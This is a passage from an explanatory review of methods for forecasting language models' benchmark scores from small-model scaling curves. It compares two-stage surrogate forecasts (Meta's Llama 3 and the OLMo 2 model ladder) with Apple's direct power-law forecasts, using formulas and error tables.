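Hu and colleagues found tasks on which the formula did not hold. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unnatural pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the pass rate rose smoothly but increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, so the curves were incomplete. Each task had only 20 questions, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

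Hu and colleagues considered whether multi-step reasoning could explain this, and proved that it would have the opposite effect. If every step follows the formula, −log P for the whole task is the sum of −log P for each step. The steps that improve quickly soon add almost nothing to the sum, so the slowest-improving step limits further progress.

Their preferred explanation is that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and the most successful one determines the result. Suppose that −ln P is 10 × N^(−0.1) for mechanism A and 40 × N^(−0.5) for mechanism B, where N is model size relative to the smallest model:

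| Relative model size | Pass rate with A | Pass rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 28% |

In the two smallest models, nearly all successes come from A. A researcher who measured those models perfectly and extended the curve would forecast 0.7% for the largest model, but the true figure is 28%. More samples would not help unless the researcher could tell which successes came from B.

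A mixture of two mechanisms fitted the five curves better than the original formula, but it also had more constants to adjust. Hu and colleagues describe their test of the idea as superficial, because they fitted curves to known results and did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

OpenAI reported a sharper change of trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have forecast a further decline.

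### Llama 3 on one science test

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage forecast that uses answer log-likelihood and extrapolates much further. The target was the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and kept those whose size gave the lowest loss for their compute. It then fitted a straight line relating training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The target used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

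For the link function, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve from log-likelihood to accuracy. It used the same small models plus the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the target's compute. Including the older models was a sensible way to deal with the flat part of the link function, since they provided accuracy data at log-likelihoods the small models had not reached. The method depends on the link function being the same for models with different training text and tokenization, which is not true in general but seems to have been close enough here. It would not have worked for an ability that no earlier model had.

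Meta calls the forecast quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, without giving the error. This is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but this ARC Challenge score was easy to forecast. The finetuned version of the model scored 96.9%, and GPT-4 had scored 96.3% a year earlier, although with different prompts. Assuming that Meta would match GPT-4 would also have given a good forecast. Scores this high are also near the top of an S-shaped curve, where even a large error in log-likelihood changes the predicted accuracy very little.

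Meta shows the forecast for only this benchmark, so its success is weak evidence of how often the method works. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method on eight benchmarks and reported the error on each.

### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues forecast the scores of two models from the openly available OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. To make the forecasts, they trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models on the same mixture of text, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four lengths of training for each size. All 16 together used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest run in the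 ladder, and the larger target used about 200 times as much.

Bhagia and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte and fitted it to

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Including N and D separately lets the formula distinguish a large model from a small one trained for a long time with the same compute. The link function had the same S-shaped form as in the DataDecide experiments, with a separate set of constants for each benchmark. For MMLU, the two fitted formulas were

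L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))).

As the loss grows, the predicted accuracy falls toward 26%, about the level of guessing among four options. For the 7-billion-parameter target, these rounded constants give a loss of about 0.75 and an accuracy of about 51%. The forecast with unrounded constants was within 0.6 points of the true score of about 49%.

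Bhagia and colleagues fitted the link function to about 1,400 copies of the ladder models saved during training. They also added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. This keeps the fitted curve from leveling off far too low, but it assumes that a good enough model would get every question right.

### Errors by benchmark and by surrogate

They repeated the forecasts with two other surrogates. One was a cross-entropy loss that compares the correct answer with the wrong options, and the other was ordinary loss on C4, a collection of web pages. The table gives errors in percentage points. PIQA tests everyday knowledge of physical objects, and Social IQa tests reasoning about social situations.

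| Benchmark | 13B model, loss on correct answer | 7B model, loss on correct answer | 7B model, loss including wrong options | 7B model, loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 2.1 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 11.1 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| ARC Easy | 10.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
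| Social IQa | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

When the surrogate was the loss on correct answers, four of the eight forecasts were within about two points for both models. The worst forecast was for ARC Challenge, the one benchmark on which Meta showed a successful forecast with nearly the same surrogate. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only about 62% on it, and errors in the surrogate affect the forecast more at mid-range scores like this than near 97%.

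No surrogate was best on every benchmark. Loss on C4 had a smaller average error than loss on correct answers for both targets, but Bhagia and colleagues recommend the loss on correct answers as a general rule. They do so partly because it did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions than the other tests. They also suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the benchmarks and would work less well in other subjects. These arguments are reasonable, but a developer who had to commit to one surrogate beforehand could not have known which would miss by one point on ARC Challenge and which by ten.

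The ladder's constants were therefore fixed without the targets' results, but the advice about which surrogate to use was based on those results, so the recommended method's errors may be larger on the next model.

Including the wrong options in the surrogate involves a trade-off. Schaeffer and colleagues had identified the probability on wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, so including it should help, and it did improve the link function. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from the targets' actual surrogate values, the average relative error was 2.75%, compared with 3.6% when the surrogate was the loss on correct answers.

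But this surrogate varies over a narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%, so a small error in forecasting the surrogate becomes a large error in the accuracy forecast. For the 13-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, the surrogate forecast was off by 4.7% and the final accuracy forecast by 19.5%.

Errors in a two-stage forecast don't always grow in this way. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss on correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.7%, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 4.2%, because the link function was shallow. On ARC Challenge, the loss was off by 7.0% and the link function by 7.6%. Both errors made the forecast too low, for a total error of 16.9%.

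### A warning sign and a format that defeated the ladder

To try to predict which forecasts would fail, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model varied over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the link function's error for the 7-billion-parameter target.

The wobble predicts the error of the whole forecast much less well, with a correlation of only about 0.3 in the same data. It was below average on ARC Challenge, where the forecast was worst. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had the largest wobble relative to its average loss, yet its forecast was off by only 1.8%. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ out of the eight main benchmarks because it was noisy.

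All these forecasts are for tests scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead listed the options in the prompt and asked the model to choose a letter. Small models can only guess in this format, so the ladder gave no basis for forecasting when larger ones would stop guessing. As the target models trained, their accuracy in this format stayed at chance and then rose quickly on all the benchmarks at once, after about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

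Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the final MMLU scores in this format only by fitting the link function to the two target models, after the rapid rise in scores. The errors were then just 0.3 and 0.4 points. But the fit used data from the first half of the smaller model's training and the first quarter of the larger one's, so a developer could not use this method to decide whether to train them. The two models also needed different link functions, so the loss on correct answers was not a valid surrogate for this version of the test.

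The same ladder could also give forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using less than half a percent of that model's compute. The errors were larger, but the benchmarks that were easier to forecast for the smaller targets tended to remain easier.

### A direct forecast from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that developers would do better to skip the surrogate. The researchers, from Apple, fitted accuracy directly to training compute with the formula

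−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

For example, a score of 40% on a test with four options becomes 0.2. If the rescaled accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.40 as compute grows sixfold, the formula predicts about 0.50 after a further 6.7-fold increase.

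OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 has nearly the same form, but it averages the logarithms of the pass rates on different problems. Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average score, so their formula predicts the original metric itself.

They fitted it to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, they made two-stage forecasts through the log-likelihood of the correct answer, with either a straight line or an S-shaped curve as the link function. They also tried a more flexible direct formula, a "broken" power law whose slope can change once.

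| Method | Average relative error on larger models | R² on the models used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped link | 6.4% | 0.974 |
| Two-stage, straight-line link | 6.7% | 0.943 |

The comparison with two-stage forecasts seems to cover only multiple-choice tests, although Krajewski and colleagues describe its figures as averages over all their benchmarks. The figures for both direct methods exactly match the averages over five such tests: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Over all 12 benchmarks, the simple power law had an average error of 4.7%, or 2.0 percentage points. Its error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and 13% in relative terms on LBPP, a set of programming problems.

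They also write that two-stage forecasts often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse. On ARC Challenge, for example, the S-shaped link fitted better than the broken power law but gave a worse forecast. On average, though, the two-stage methods fitted the small models worse than either direct method. They attribute the worse forecasts to errors in the predicted log-likelihood, which grow when the link function converts it to accuracy. The ladder results confirm that this can happen, as on ARC Challenge, but they also show that a shallow link can make the errors smaller.

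### Whether the choice of surrogate matters

Krajewski and colleagues compared several surrogates, including log-probability, loss and the Brier score, by fitting an S-shaped curve that maps each one to accuracy. Every curve fitted well, with R² above 0.95. The researchers concluded that people can use whichever surrogate is most convenient.

An R² above 0.95 describes how well a curve fits models whose accuracy is already known, so this result need not contradict the ladder results, in which changing the surrogate changed the error on ARC Challenge from 13 points to less than one. Among models trained with one recipe, even file size could fit accuracy that well. Krajewski and colleagues made their two-stage forecasts with only one surrogate, so they did not test whether the others would have extrapolated equally well. Bhagia and colleagues compared forecasts from three surrogates, which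 makes their results better evidence on this question.

The two groups also disagree about direct forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues combined their two formulas into one that predicts accuracy from N and D without a surrogate. They report average errors of more than 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size. Their direct formula had seven constants, fitted to the final results of only 16 models. The simple power law has two constants, and Krajewski and colleagues had many more training runs. So the earlier failure may be due more to a formula too complicated for the data than to a general weakness of direct forecasts.

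### Limits of the Apple result

The test covered a fairly narrow range of conditions, since the models shared one architecture and one training recipe. When the researchers changed the training text to C4, the formula still fitted the small models well on eight benchmarks, but performance on code and math stayed near chance. A developer who changes the mixture of training text therefore has to fit new curves.

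The benchmarks were also familiar, and models were known to improve steadily on them. Lourie and colleagues examined a wider set of 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple link function on only 39% of them. The 6.7-fold increase in compute was also small, about a third of the 18-fold range over which Patel and colleagues tested their chosen surrogates.

The most important limit is that the fits used only runs that scored at least five points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded the other runs because the scores were too noisy. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Excluding noisy runs is good practice, but it leaves out the case surrogates were proposed for, in which every small model still scores near chance. The comparison shows that a surrogate can be unnecessary once small models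 have begun to succeed at a task, but it does not test which method is better before then.

Direct forecasts do have a practical advantage on tasks with no obvious surrogate, such as programming problems with many correct solutions. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to predict how often a model solves at least one of k attempts:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

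Here Q is the share of problems solved within k attempts, and α, β and δ are constants that can be positive or negative in this version. The HumanEval fit used runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and at most 32 attempts, and its average relative error on the remaining results was 7.9%. A version with separate terms for parameters and training tokens had an average error of 6.4% on runs with more compute or much longer training than those in the fit.

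The table below lists the main forecasts. Their errors are not directly comparable, because the distances and benchmarks differ and some errors are relative while others are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Fixed beforehand | Distance in compute | Error | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 on HumanEval | Predictions registered before training ended | At least 1,000 times | No figure; too high for the easiest group | The 15 hardest problems and the overall score |
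| Hu and colleagues: 2.4B model on three tasks | Curves fitted to models of up to 1.5B | 2.5 times | 0.05% to 19% with a curve per question | Multiple-choice tests and tasks that departed from the formula |
| Meta: Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge | Log-likelihood line from small models; link also used Llama 2 | 3,800 times for log-likelihood, about 50 for the link | No figure; slightly too low | All other benchmarks |
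| Bhagia and colleagues: 7B and 13B models on eight tests | Curves fitted to 16 small models; surrogates compared afterward | About 80 and 200 times | 0.3 to 11.1 points; averages of 3.8 and 4.2 | Answers given as letters; two noisy tests |
| Krajewski and colleagues: direct forecast | Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0% on five tests, 4.7% on twelve | Runs less than five points above chance; other recipes |
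| Krajewski and colleagues: two-stage forecast | Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 times | 6.4% to 6.7% | Surrogates other than log-likelihood |
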